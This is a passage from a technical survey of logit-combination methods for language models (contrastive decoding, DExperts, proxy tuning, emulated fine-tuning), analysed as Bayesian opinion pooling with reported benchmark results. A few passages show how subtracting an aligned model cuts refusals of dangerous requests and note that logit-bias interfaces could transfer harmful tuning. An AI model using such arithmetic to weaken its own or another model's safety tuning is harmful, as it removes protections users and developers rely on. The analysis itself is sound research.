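Suppose the expert is the amateur updated on some extra evidence g, so that E(x) ∝ A(x)·g(x). The ratio E(x)/A(x) is then proportional to g(x), so the method picks the token that the extra evidence most strongly supports, however improbable that token was beforehand. A doctor who worked this way would diagnose the disease that best fitted the latest test result, even if that disease was very rare.

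Unanimity preservation fails for the same reason. Suppose both models give three tokens the probabilities 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02. The ratio of the two models' probabilities is 1 for every token, so without the cutoff all three would tie. The cutoff of 0.088 removes only the third token, and the first two still tie, although both models give the first almost nine times the probability of the second. When Li and colleagues used the same model as expert and amateur, the text became highly repetitive.

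Some of the paper's experiments departed even further from unanimity. Those with GPT-2 set the amateur's temperature to 0.5, which doubles its logits and makes the weights 1 and −2. If both models assigned probabilities (0.88, 0.10, 0.02), the second token would now score higher than the first, and sampling would choose it 90% of the time. Such agreement was probably less common in practice, because the amateur was given only the last token of the prompt.

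The cutoff corrects some of the errors that subtraction causes. Li and colleagues give two examples. After "unic", both models assign a probability of about 0.99 to the token that completes "unicorn", so its score is close to zero and worse continuations score higher. In the other example, the nonsensical token "NetMessage" has a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur, so its ratio is in the tens of thousands and it gets the highest score. The cutoff removes "NetMessage" and every alternative to the correct ending of "unicorn". When Li and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL without the cutoff, MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

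Under unanimity preservation, a token that is implausible under both models stays implausible, and a token that both rank first stays first. The cutoff always guarantees the first property, but it guarantees the second only when the expert is confident. If the top token's probability exceeds 1/1.1, or about 0.91, the other tokens together have less than a tenth of that probability, so the cutoff removes them all. In the three-token example, the top probability is 0.88, which is slightly too low for this guarantee.

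### Weights that sum to one

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the cutoff but changed the weights to 1 + β and −β:

P(x) ∝ E(x)^(1+β) · A(x)^(−β) = E(x) · (E(x)/A(x))^β.

The expert's distribution now stays in the formula, and β sets the strength of the contrast. Because the weights sum to one, the formula is externally Bayesian, as shown earlier, and returns the common distribution when E and A are identical.

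Both properties hold for the formula without the cutoff. With the cutoff, two models that agree on (0.88, 0.10, 0.02) produce about (0.90, 0.10, 0), so unanimity is preserved only approximately. The result can also depend on whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. If the evidence makes the first token five times less likely relative to the others, the third token survives only if the models receive the evidence before pooling, because that lowers the cutoff enough to keep it.

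The formula has a precedent in the pooling of human forecasts. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives the forecasters' shared prior a weight of one minus the sum of their own weights. With a single forecaster of weight 1 + β, the prior's weight is −β, which matches the amateur's weight in the formula, so the amateur takes the place of the prior. Neyman describes similar rules as ways to extremise a forecast, or push it further from the prior. In the notation above, P(x) ∝ A(x)·g(x)^(1+β), so the formula counts the expert's extra evidence 1 + β times. If the expert had already used that evidence correctly, the right value of β would be zero. Contrast can help only if the expert's distribution is too close to the amateur's.

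O'Brien and Lewis tested untuned LLaMA models, mostly pairing a 65-billion-parameter expert with a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with β = 0.5.

| Test | Expert alone | With contrast |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 84.2 | 87.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| Bare arithmetic, up to four digits | 58.4 | 57.6 |
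| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 72.2 | 69.9 |
| OpenBookQA (factual recall) | 60.0 | 57.8 |

On GSM8K, the expert alone always chose its most probable token. The cutoff never removes that token, so the cutoff alone would have changed nothing, and the gain must come from the subtraction. Accuracy depended heavily on the strength of the contrast, falling from 57.7% with β = 0.25 to 44.6% with β = 1, well below the expert's own score.

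O'Brien and Lewis also found that equal weights did worse than giving the amateur less weight than the expert. If the expert's weight a is larger than the amateur's subtracted weight b, dividing both by a − b makes the signed weights sum to one and changes only the sampling temperature. If a = b, this division is impossible, and no temperature restores unanimity.

### What a negative weight breaks

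Even when the weights sum to one, raising A's probability for a token lowers that token's probability in the result. *Composite Bayesian inference* rules out negative weights because they violate monotonicity, the requirement that if every member considers one outcome less probable than another, the pool should too. For example, if E = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), A = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and β = 0.5, the result is about (0.39, 0.52, 0.09), so the second token comes first although both models favour the first. The cutoff doesn't prevent this, because all three tokens pass it. With this β, a shared ranking of two tokens reverses whenever A's log-odds between them are more than three times E's.

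Subtracting a model is harmful if it is the well-behaved one. For example, someone might use an aligned small model as the amateur to sharpen a large model's reasoning. If the small model refuses a dangerous request with probability 0.9 and the large one with probability 0.6, then with β = 0.5 the combination's odds of refusing are 1.5^1.5 / 9^0.5, or about 0.61. It therefore refuses only 38% of the time, although each model alone refuses more often than not.

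The geometric pool's limit on harmful output also disappears. A negative weight reverses Hölder's inequality, so the total unnormalised probability of harmful outputs is *at least* E(H)^(1+β) / A(H)^β. This lower bound rises as the amateur produces harm less often. The identity for the Kullback–Leibler divergence still holds, because it needs only weights that sum to one, but P now minimises (1+β)·KL(R‖E) − β·KL(R‖A), which favours distance from the amateur whether the amateur is right or wrong.

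### Extrapolating to a larger model

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, interpret the subtraction as a forecast of what a still larger model would compute. Suppose a token's logit changes along a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases. The amateur and the expert supply two points on the line, and contrastive decoding continues it beyond the expert. Their theorem uses weights 1 and −1/T, where T is the amateur's temperature and exceeds 1. Rescaled to sum to one, these are 1 + β and −β with β = 1/(T − 1). The hypothetical model's size then follows from the same weights:

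size = (expert's size)^(1+β) / (amateur's size)^β.

For the LLaMA models with 65 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and β = 0.5, the hypothetical size is about 430 billion parameters. The theorem does not cover equal weights, which would make this size infinite.

On this interpretation, the method works to the extent that the straight line is accurate. Chang and colleagues use this interpretation to explain why a larger size gap helps, since two distant points support a longer extrapolation, and why the models should come from the same family. If the models learned from different texts, the subtraction would also reverse the amateur's biases. The same thing happens in the refusal example, where the models differ in tuning instead of texts.

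The straight line also explains a failure that Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, the prompt asks which animals can fly without a backbone, and states that invertebrates have no backbone and that bees are flying invertebrates. Even a tiny model can answer "Bees". The expert also gives some probability to "Invertebrates", while the amateur gives it very little. Suppose the logits for "Bees" and "Invertebrates" are 5 and 0 in the amateur and 6 and 4 in the expert. With β = 1, the extrapolated logits are 7 and 8, so the worse answer scores higher. "Bees" gains less because the amateur already gave it a high logit. The cutoff does not help, because both answers are probable enough under the expert to pass it.

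The proposed remedy, Asymptotic Probability Decoding, replaces the line with a curve that levels off. During training, it uses models of intermediate size to estimate the probability each token would approach as model size grew without limit. It then fine-tunes the amateur so that subtracting its output from the expert's gives that estimate. Generation takes no more computation than standard contrastive decoding, because only the expert and the fine-tuned amateur run. The amateur's output is now a learned correction to the expert rather than an opinion about the next token.

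Chang and colleagues tested the method on Pythia, a family of open models, using a 6.9-billion-parameter model as the expert. They measured perplexity on the correct answers, which is lower when the model gives those answers higher probability.

| | CommonsenseQA | LAMBADA | QASC, with relevant facts | QASC, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 6.9 billion | 8.38 | 2.26 | 5.70 | 8.13 |
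| Contrastive decoding | 6.18 | 2.24 | 5.69 | 7.74 |
| Asymptotic Probability Decoding | 5.88 | 2.13 | 5.02 | 7.77 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 8.14 | 2.19 | 4.78 | 7.61 |

The remedy helps on QASC when the prompt contains the facts, and makes almost no difference when it doesn't. This fits the diagnosis, since the facts make the answer obvious. In open-ended writing with an OPT expert, the share of names that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia pages fell from 36.0% under contrastive decoding to 32.3% with the remedy. The variety of wording was similar, but the share of continuations with severe repetition rose from 2.5% to 5.2%. Chang and colleagues are unsure whether such curves would fit models trained on human preferences, which is the case that matters most for alignment.

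### Where contrast helps and where it harms

Economists encountered negative weights when combining forecasts. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) concludes that such weights emerge when highly correlated forecasts have similar variances. According to *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026), the best weight for the less accurate of two forecasters turns negative once the correlation between their errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5 and the correlation is 0.9, the best weights are about 1.64 and −0.64, and they reduce the error variance from the better forecaster's 1 to 0.78. The worse forecaster is useful because subtracting its forecast cancels part of the error the two share. If the errors were independent, the same weights would raise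 the variance to about 3.6.

*EpiCoDe* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about logits. It treats each model's logits as those of a perfect model plus an error, and shows that contrast shrinks the error when the expert's and amateur's errors are perfectly correlated and enlarges it when they are independent. A good amateur therefore makes the same errors as the expert, but larger. This helps explain some puzzling results. O'Brien and Lewis found that a fully trained 7-billion-parameter amateur slightly lowered the 65-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score, to 49.9%, while the same amateur stopped about a tenth of the way through training raised it to 57.0%. Li and colleagues got poor text with a much weaker amateur, which predicted each word from the previous two, because its errors were unlike the expert's.

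Many recent tests use a single model as both expert and amateur, with a normal input for the expert and a damaged one for the amateur. Developers hoped this would stop image-captioning models from mentioning objects that are not there. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the subtraction from that of the cutoff. The table shows the percentage of captions that mentioned an absent object.

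| | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 |
| Cutoff only | 53.4 | 23.5 |
| Cutoff and contrast with a noisy image | 57.2 | 28.8 |
| Cutoff and contrast with the least informative image parts | 51.8 | 29.6 |
| Always the most probable token | 50.0 | 22.8 |

Adding the contrast improved on the cutoff alone in only one of the four comparisons, and always taking the most probable token did best. On LLaVA, replacing the noisy-image contrast with random numbers of similar size lowered the rate from 57.2% to 51.4%. Bendre and colleagues attribute the failure to cancellation. The model given the damaged input still detected much of what was in the image, so this information largely canceled out of the difference between its logits and the expert's. The result still contained the information, because weights of 2 and −1 add this difference to the expert's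 own logits, but the difference contributed almost nothing useful.

Other comparisons are more favourable to contrastive decoding. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, point out that it favours a correct token over a wrong one only if the gap between expert and amateur logits is larger for the correct token. On yes-or-no questions about objects in images, AvisC raised the rate of correct "yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered the rate of false ones from 8.1% to 7.0%. Another method, SID, raised both rates, yet its overall accuracy was higher than AvisC's (84.7% against 84.5%), largely because it answered "yes" more often. A higher benchmark score can therefore reflect a change in answering habits as much as better perception.

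The clearest recent gain comes from models that answer questions about sound. In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the logits each model computed without the audio. Qwen2.5-Omni's average on one benchmark rose from 69.6% to 82.7%. Bendre and colleagues' explanation does not apply here, because the baseline always took the most probable token and this version of contrast had no cutoff. But on a second benchmark, two other models' scores fell, one from 62.1% to 59.2% and the other from 75.0% to 73.9%.

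The difference came from the kinds of mistakes each model made. On average, the two best contrastive methods corrected 41% of the errors in which Qwen2.5-Omni claimed to hear no audio and 34% of its guesses and refusals, but only about 20% of its confident or reasoned errors. The other two models made almost entirely confident or reasoned errors. As the analysis of correlated errors predicts, contrast removed the mistakes that the model would also have made without the audio. It also reduced refusals, which was desirable here because the questions had answers.

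Cancellation can be useful if the developer chooses a suitable amateur. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) uses a tuned model as the expert and its own base model as the amateur, to separate instruction-following ability from pretraining knowledge. The two models share most of their knowledge, so the subtraction removes much of it and leaves mainly the effect of tuning. Proxy tuning adds the difference between a tuned model and its base to a larger model.

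## Proxy tuning: adding a small model's learned change to a large one

Proxy tuning runs three models on the same text: a large base model L, a small tuned model S, and S₀, the small base model from which developers made S. At each step, the program adds S's logits to L's and subtracts S₀'s. In probabilities, the rule is

P(x) ∝ L(x) · S(x) / S₀(x).

The ratio S(x)/S₀(x) is the factor by which tuning changed the small model's probability for token x. The program multiplies L's probability for x by the same factor, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes this method as a substitute for tuning L directly.

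In the running example, S = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and L = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Suppose S₀ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Tuning then multiplied the small model's probabilities by 3.5, 0.67 and 0.2, and multiplying L by these factors and renormalising gives about (0.52, 0.30, 0.18). If S₀ were equal to S, every factor would be 1 and the result would be L, even though S strongly favours the first token. Proxy tuning uses only the change from S₀ to S, whereas a geometric pool uses S's probabilities whether or not they came from tuning.

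Proxy tuning removes a major drawback of the geometric pool. On the two earlier prompts, an equal-weight geometric pool was right 91% of the time, because only L knew the date and only S favoured declining the dangerous request, each by 99 to 1. If S₀ gives even odds on both prompts, proxy tuning names the right date 99% of the time, because S and S₀ cancel. It also declines the dangerous request 99% of the time, because L receives the whole shift from S₀ to S. The outcome still depends on L's original odds. If they were 99 to 1 in favour of complying, the same shift would only bring them to even.

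Liu and colleagues also group the terms as S(x) · (L(x)/S₀(x)). Contrastive decoding uses the ratio in brackets to compare a large model with a small one, and here it gives S some of the benefit of larger-scale pretraining. Proxy tuning needs contrastive decoding's cutoff less, because if tuning leaves the small model's probability for a nonsensical token such as "NetMessage" unchanged, S and S₀ cancel and the token keeps its tiny probability under L, apart from rescaling.

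### Origin in DExperts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, devised a more general formula to stop GPT-2 from writing toxic text. (Alisa Liu is the first author of both papers.) They trained an expert, N, on online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and an anti-expert, T, on comments that at least half the annotators had. The combination was

P(x) ∝ L(x) · (N(x)/T(x))^α,

where α sets the strength of the steering. They set α to 2 and generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The table shows how often an automatic classifier found at least one toxic continuation, and the text's perplexity under a larger model, which is lower for more fluent text.

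| | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 Large with large expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| GPT-2 Large with small expert and anti-expert | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| GPT-2 Large with anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |

On its own, the expert was almost as toxic as GPT-2, so a geometric pool of the two would probably have achieved little. The useful signal was in the ratio of N to T, which canceled many of the patterns both had learned from the same kind of comments and left the difference in toxicity. The improvement was smaller in human ratings than in the classifier's scores, since raters judged the combination less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse.

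The last row uses L itself in place of N, which makes the weights 3 and −2. This moves the output away from the anti-expert but does not determine what to write instead. O'Brien and Lewis later used the same form, with a much smaller β, to improve reasoning. In this experiment it reduced toxicity but produced the least fluent text of any row. It did even worse in a sentiment test. On prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively 25 times out of 25, the full method produced positive text 36% of the time, and the version with only an anti-expert did so 4% of the time.

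Proxy tuning sets α to 1 and replaces the two opposed specialists with the tuned and untuned versions of one small model. The ratio of their probabilities then isolates what the small model learned from tuning, which allows a comparison with Bayesian updating.

### A shared prior and private evidence

Suppose two people share a prior p. One learns something with likelihood function f, and the other learns something else, with likelihood function g, so their opinions are P₁ ∝ p·f and P₂ ∝ p·g. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, anyone who had both would hold p·f·g. Multiplying the two opinions gives p²·f·g, which counts the prior twice. The right combination is therefore

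P(x) ∝ P₁(x) · P₂(x) / p(x).

Dietrich and List, following earlier work by Dietrich, derive this formula from the calibrating distribution P₀. If no member has private evidence, all of them hold p, and the group should hold p too. A multiplicative pool of n such members gives P₀·pⁿ, which is proportional to p only if P₀ is proportional to 1/pⁿ⁻¹, or 1/p for two members.

For example, suppose two doctors know that 10% of patients with a certain symptom have an infection. Each runs a different test on the same patient and puts the probability of infection at 50%. Each test has raised the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of 9, so together they raise the odds to 9:1, or 90%. The formula gives the same answer, since 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1 is nine times 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.9. A linear pool, a geometric pool and a plain product would all return 50%, because none of them uses the 10% the doctors started from.

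Proxy tuning has this form, with S₀ as the prior. S is S₀ plus the evidence from tuning and, on this reading, L is S₀ plus whatever a larger model learns. Koliander and colleagues show that dividing out the prior in this way is correct for a "supra-Bayesian" observer, who treats the members' opinions as data, if the members' observations are independent given the outcome. Their generalised rule also covers the strength parameter α. If L has exponent 1 and S has exponent α, the prior has exponent −α, and the rule becomes L(x)·(S(x)/S₀(x))^α. They prove that the generalised rule is correct in a linear Gaussian model, but language models may not resemble such a model.

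Counting S₀ as a third member gives weights of 1, 1 and −1. These sum to one, so the rule preserves unanimity and is externally Bayesian, as shown earlier. Both properties hold for any α, because 1 + α − α is always 1.

Evidence that reaches all three models therefore multiplies the result by its likelihood f exactly once. When α = 1, so does evidence that reaches only S or only L. Neither the geometric pool nor the multiplicative pool counts both shared and private evidence exactly once, because counting private evidence once requires each member to have a weight of one, while counting shared evidence once requires the weights to sum to one. Subtracting S₀ meets both requirements for S and L, but the group of three loses individualwise Bayesianity because evidence that reaches only S₀ counts against the outcomes it supports.

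The unanimity result requires all three models to agree. When S and L agree with each other but not with S₀, the combined probability can be more extreme than the one they share, as with the two doctors. This is appropriate if S and L arrived at that probability independently.

### Where the assumptions fail

The first assumption, a shared prior, is not literally true of language models. L did not begin as S₀ and then learn more. Both started from random parameters, and models in one family often learn from much the same text. Dietrich and List's formula for members with different priors makes this less of a problem. It starts from a prior for the group and multiplies it by each member's change from its own prior:

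P(x) ∝ p(x) · (S(x)/p_S(x)) · (L(x)/p_L(x)).

If the group adopts L's prior, p and p_L cancel. If S₀ is also S's prior, this leaves L(x)·S(x)/S₀(x), which is proxy tuning again. Dietrich and List suggest using a geometric mean of the members' priors for the group, but L's prior is a reasonable choice if L is the better-informed model.

A harder condition is that tuning must mean the same thing for L as for S, because this framework lets people disagree about priors but requires them to agree about what the evidence supports. Suppose S knows few dates, and tuning taught it to admit this, raising its odds of answering "I don't know" instead of naming a date by a factor of 81, from 1:9 to 9:1. L knows the date, and its odds of answering "I don't know" are 1:99. Proxy tuning multiplies these odds by 81 anyway, so the combination declines to answer 45% of the time, even though L didn't need the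 correction.

The two models' private information must also not overlap, because proxy tuning counts shared evidence twice. Let h be evidence that both models acquired beyond S₀, so that S ∝ S₀·f·h and L ∝ S₀·g·h. The correct result is proportional to S₀·f·g·h, but proxy tuning gives S₀·f·g·h². Suppose S₀ is evenly split between refusing and complying, and S and L each moved to 80% for refusing after learning only from the same published guidelines. The combined probability should still be 80%, but proxy tuning multiplies the 4 to 1 odds of refusing by 4 again, giving 16 to 1, or 94%.

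Lowering α reduces the double counting, but it weakens the new evidence f along with the repeated evidence h. It is better to subtract a small model that has already learned h, because the ratio then contains only f. Correlated evidence causes similar trouble even when S and L have no items in common. If S learned a false claim from one web page and L learned it from another page that copied the first, the two pages together provide little more evidence than one, but the formula treats them as independent evidence.

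### The Llama 2 experiments

Liu and colleagues tested proxy tuning on Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). For general instruction-following, they used the 7B chat model as S and the 7B base model as S₀. For code, S was a 7B Llama model further trained on code, mainly Python. For each of two single-task tests, they trained S on that task's examples.

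The table gives the results for the 70B model. The last column shows how much of the advantage of size proxy tuning keeps, calculated as its lead over the tuned 7B model divided by the lead of a directly tuned 70B model over that same 7B model.

| Test | 70B base | Tuned 7B | 70B, proxy-tuned | 70B, tuned directly | Advantage of size kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (% toxic, lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
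| AlpacaFarm (win rate on open-ended instructions) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 70% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | – |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 27% |
| GSM (arithmetic word problems) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 31% |
| TriviaQA, S trained on the task | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 95% |
| GSM, S trained on the task | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 49% |
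| CodexEval (code) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 9% |
| DS-1000 (code) | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | −21% |

Behaviour transferred well. Toxic responses fell from 67.4% to zero, and the win rate on AlpacaFarm came within 2.4 points of direct tuning. In one ToxiGen example, the 13B base model continued a list of hateful statements about disabled people, while the proxy-tuned version refused to continue the list and objected to it.

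Liu and colleagues report that proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap between the 70B base model and its directly tuned version, on average over the first five tests. The figure was about 97% on AlpacaFarm but only 53% on arithmetic, and it exceeded 100% on open-ended TruthfulQA, where proxy tuning beat direct tuning. The gap is measured from a low starting point, because the base model often fails to address the question at all. By the same measure, the tuned 7B model alone closes about 76% of the gap. Most of the reported gain was therefore available from S alone, and only the remainder can justify running all three models.

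That remainder was largest for factual recall. On TriviaQA, S supplied the format and L supplied the facts, and the combination nearly matched direct tuning. In arithmetic, the combination kept between a third and a half of the advantage of size. One plausible reason for the smaller share is that a 70B model learns better ways of solving problems from tuning than a 7B model does, and S can't supply methods it didn't learn.

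On code, the combination lost to S in three of four comparisons. The 13B version, for example, scored 65.7 and 42.8 on the two tests, against 68.9 and 53.6 for the 7B code model alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger-scale general pretraining does not help a model already tuned for a particular domain. But directly tuned larger models did much better, so size did help when the large model itself learned from the code. Double counting could also have played a part, since L and S both knew more about code than S₀ did and some of that knowledge must have overlapped. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

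Liu and colleagues also examined which tokens the method promotes. In equations written by the 13B model, proxy tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left-hand side, where the model sets up the reasoning, and 0.056 on the right-hand side, where there is one correct answer. On TruthfulQA, it favoured wording such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". They conclude that instruction tuning mainly affects reasoning and style, not knowledge. The equation result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a base model may already give the right-hand answer a high probability, leaving little room for an increase.

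The method could do more than make small changes of style. The training examples for the arithmetic task put four hash symbols before the final answer, a format that only S had been trained on. More than 99.7% of the combination's answers used it. The ratio S/S₀ can evidently be large enough to make a token that is very unlikely under L the most likely one in the combination.

The main experiments fixed α at 1. In a sweep from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA, answers became steadily more truthful as α rose but were most informative at 0.4. Liu and colleagues think that some tuning helps the model address the question, while too much makes it more likely to decline to answer. As in the "I don't know" example, truthfulness rises partly because the model answers less often. A developer who chooses α by truthfulness alone would therefore pick a less useful model.

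### Different vocabularies

Proxy tuning at first worked mostly within single model families, because the models needed a common vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this restriction by converting each model's output into a distribution over the next byte. Its program keeps a tree of the valid token sequences that could spell out the text so far, including those whose last token runs past the end of the text. It groups these sequences by the byte that follows the text and adds up the probabilities in each group.

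They used the method to steer Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B with the tuned and base versions of OLMo2-1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| | Llama-3.1-8B base | Tuned OLMo2-1B | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

On AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended instructions, the combination only tied with the small model, so the 8B model added nothing measurable. On the other two tests, the combination beat both models by more than 20 points. The MMLU gain comes partly from answering in the expected way, since the base model's 27.8% was close to the 25% expected from guessing. The arithmetic gain is more impressive, because the prompt contained five worked examples and the base model could already answer more than half the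 questions. The experiment did not include a directly tuned Llama-3.1-8B for comparison, so it does not show how much of the possible improvement the method captured.

These models come from different developers, so OLMo2-1B's base version is unlikely to be a prior that Llama shares. The success on arithmetic better fits the weaker condition that S's change is good evidence for L too. One drawback of the conversion is that generating a byte at a time takes several steps for each ordinary token. Another is that multiplying probabilities violates marginalisation, so combining the models byte by byte need not give the same distribution over texts as combining them token by token, even when they all share a vocabulary.

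### Transferring long reasoning

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, apply the formula to models that reason at length before answering. They call the method ThinkLogit and the small model S the guider. In the July 2026 version, L is Qwen2.5-32B, a base model not trained to reason this way, and the guider is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was trained on long solutions from a much larger reasoning model. The table gives average accuracy over eight attempts, in per cent.

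| | Guider, 1.5B | L, 32B | ThinkLogit | 32B model with full reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 |
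| Average | 33.1 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 60.2 |

The combination beat both of its components on every test and raised L's average by 21.5%. It closed 30% of the gap to a 32B model trained on 800,000 examples and 45% of the gap to one trained on 1,000. By the measure used for Llama 2, it kept about 35% of the advantage of size, close to the 31% for arithmetic with the Llama 2 chat models. The method therefore still combined skills usefully in newer models, but it did not provide most of what a large model gains from its own reasoning training.

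A stronger guider, with 7B parameters, helped a great deal, raising the score on AIME 2024 to 35.8 and on AMC 2023 to 69.9. Zhang and colleagues do not compare these scores with the 7B guider's own, so the results do not show that the combination was better than the guider alone. The method also worked across model families, raising accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems by up to 25.9 points. This required a one-time step that matched each token to the most similarly spelled token in the other model's vocabulary.

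One experiment shows how to avoid counting the same training twice. Zhang and colleagues took a 32B model already trained on long solutions and steered it with a small model that had received the same kind of training, followed by reinforcement learning. They subtracted the small model's version from before reinforcement learning, which left only the effect of the reinforcement learning. The 32B model had less left to learn, and its accuracy rose modestly, from 45.8% to 47.5% on AIME 2024 and from 35.0% to 37.9% on AIME 2025.

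A variant, ThinkLogit-DPO, trains the guider to complement L. It uses pairs of solutions in which one model was right and the other wrong, and trains the guider to prefer the right one, whichever model wrote it. The guider thus learns to change L's output more where L fails and to preserve L's correct answers. This raised the average improvement from 21.5% to 24.2%. On AMC 2023, the score rose from 62.2 to 63.7 with both kinds of pair, but fell to 57.2 with only the pairs in which the guider was right and to 51.9 with only those in which L was right. The training used maths problems, and the code score dropped from 54.1 to 52.4.

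Some failures occurred because the combination picked up reasoning habits without the judgement to use them well. Reasoning models often write "Wait" and check their work, and the combination did so even when nothing was wrong. In one problem about a game, it correctly worked out that a player facing 21 tokens wins, then listed 21 among the losing positions. This mistake broke a simple repeating pattern, so the model worked through the game case by case instead. In another problem, it repeated the same derivation for more than 1,000 tokens before guessing. In these cases, the ratio S/S₀ made further reasoning more likely but did not supply the missing idea, which L could not supply either.

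Zhang and colleagues found that α = 1 worked best, as the formula for independent evidence would suggest. They justify the method differently, by interpreting S/S₀ as the reward that training gave each response. Emulated fine-tuning relies on the same interpretation.

### Access to probabilities

Proxy tuning needs no access to L's parameters, but in its full form it needs both small models and L's logit for every token in the vocabulary at every step. Anyone running a model with public weights can obtain these logits. Running the extra models slows generation, from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens a second in Zhang and colleagues' test, although running all three models in parallel would recover much of the lost speed.

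Commercial interfaces have offered much less. When Liu and colleagues applied DExperts to a small version of GPT-3, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens. DExperts still cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%. But a short list limits what S can do, because the program can reorder the tokens on the list but cannot add any. If L's list contains no token that could open a refusal, the program cannot start one at that step, however S has been tuned.

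When Liu and colleagues tested proxy tuning on GPT-3.5, its interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partly written answer. They therefore used multiple-choice questions about the news, which need only a one-token answer. The questions dated from June 2022 to December 2023, after GPT-3.5's training data reportedly ended in September 2021. They trained a 7B Llama 2 model on articles retrieved for those questions, which raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding the small model's learned change to GPT-3.5 raised the larger model's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%.

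In this test, S had unusually close to ideal private evidence, because most of the articles were probably too recent for GPT-3.5 to have seen. But S was still wrong more often than right after training on the relevant articles, and the small gain shows that private evidence is not enough if S has learned it poorly.

Proxy tuning could also be done without reading L's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues point to a setting in OpenAI's interface, documented in 2025, that lets users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. A program could enter log(S(x)/S₀(x)) as the adjustment for each candidate token x, and the provider's softmax would then produce the proxy-tuned probabilities. The adjustments change after every generated token, so each token would need a separate request, and the interface would have to accept a partly written reply. A provider that allows this also has to consider misuse,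 because the formula transfers harmful changes as readily as good ones.

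## Emulated fine-tuning: knowledge from one size, behaviour from another

Emulated fine-tuning uses the same formula as proxy tuning, L(x)·S(x)/S₀(x), but Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) designed it to study what pretraining and fine-tuning each contribute to a model. Developers pretrain most chat models on a huge body of text and then fine-tune them on a much smaller set of examples or preferences. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, they combined the pretraining of a model of one size with the fine-tuning of a model of another size, in both directions, and measured what changed. Their study is the most direct test of whether capabilities and behaviour can come from different models.

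### Reward with a penalty for change

In reinforcement learning, a reward function r(x) scores each response x to a prompt, and training raises the model's average score. Average reward alone makes a poor target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. If B is the base model and R is any candidate for the tuned one, training maximises

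J(R) = Σ R(x)·r(x) − β·KL(R‖B),

where β sets the cost of departing from B. To find the best R, define P(x) = B(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z as the normaliser. Then r(x) equals β·log(P(x)/B(x)) + β·log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

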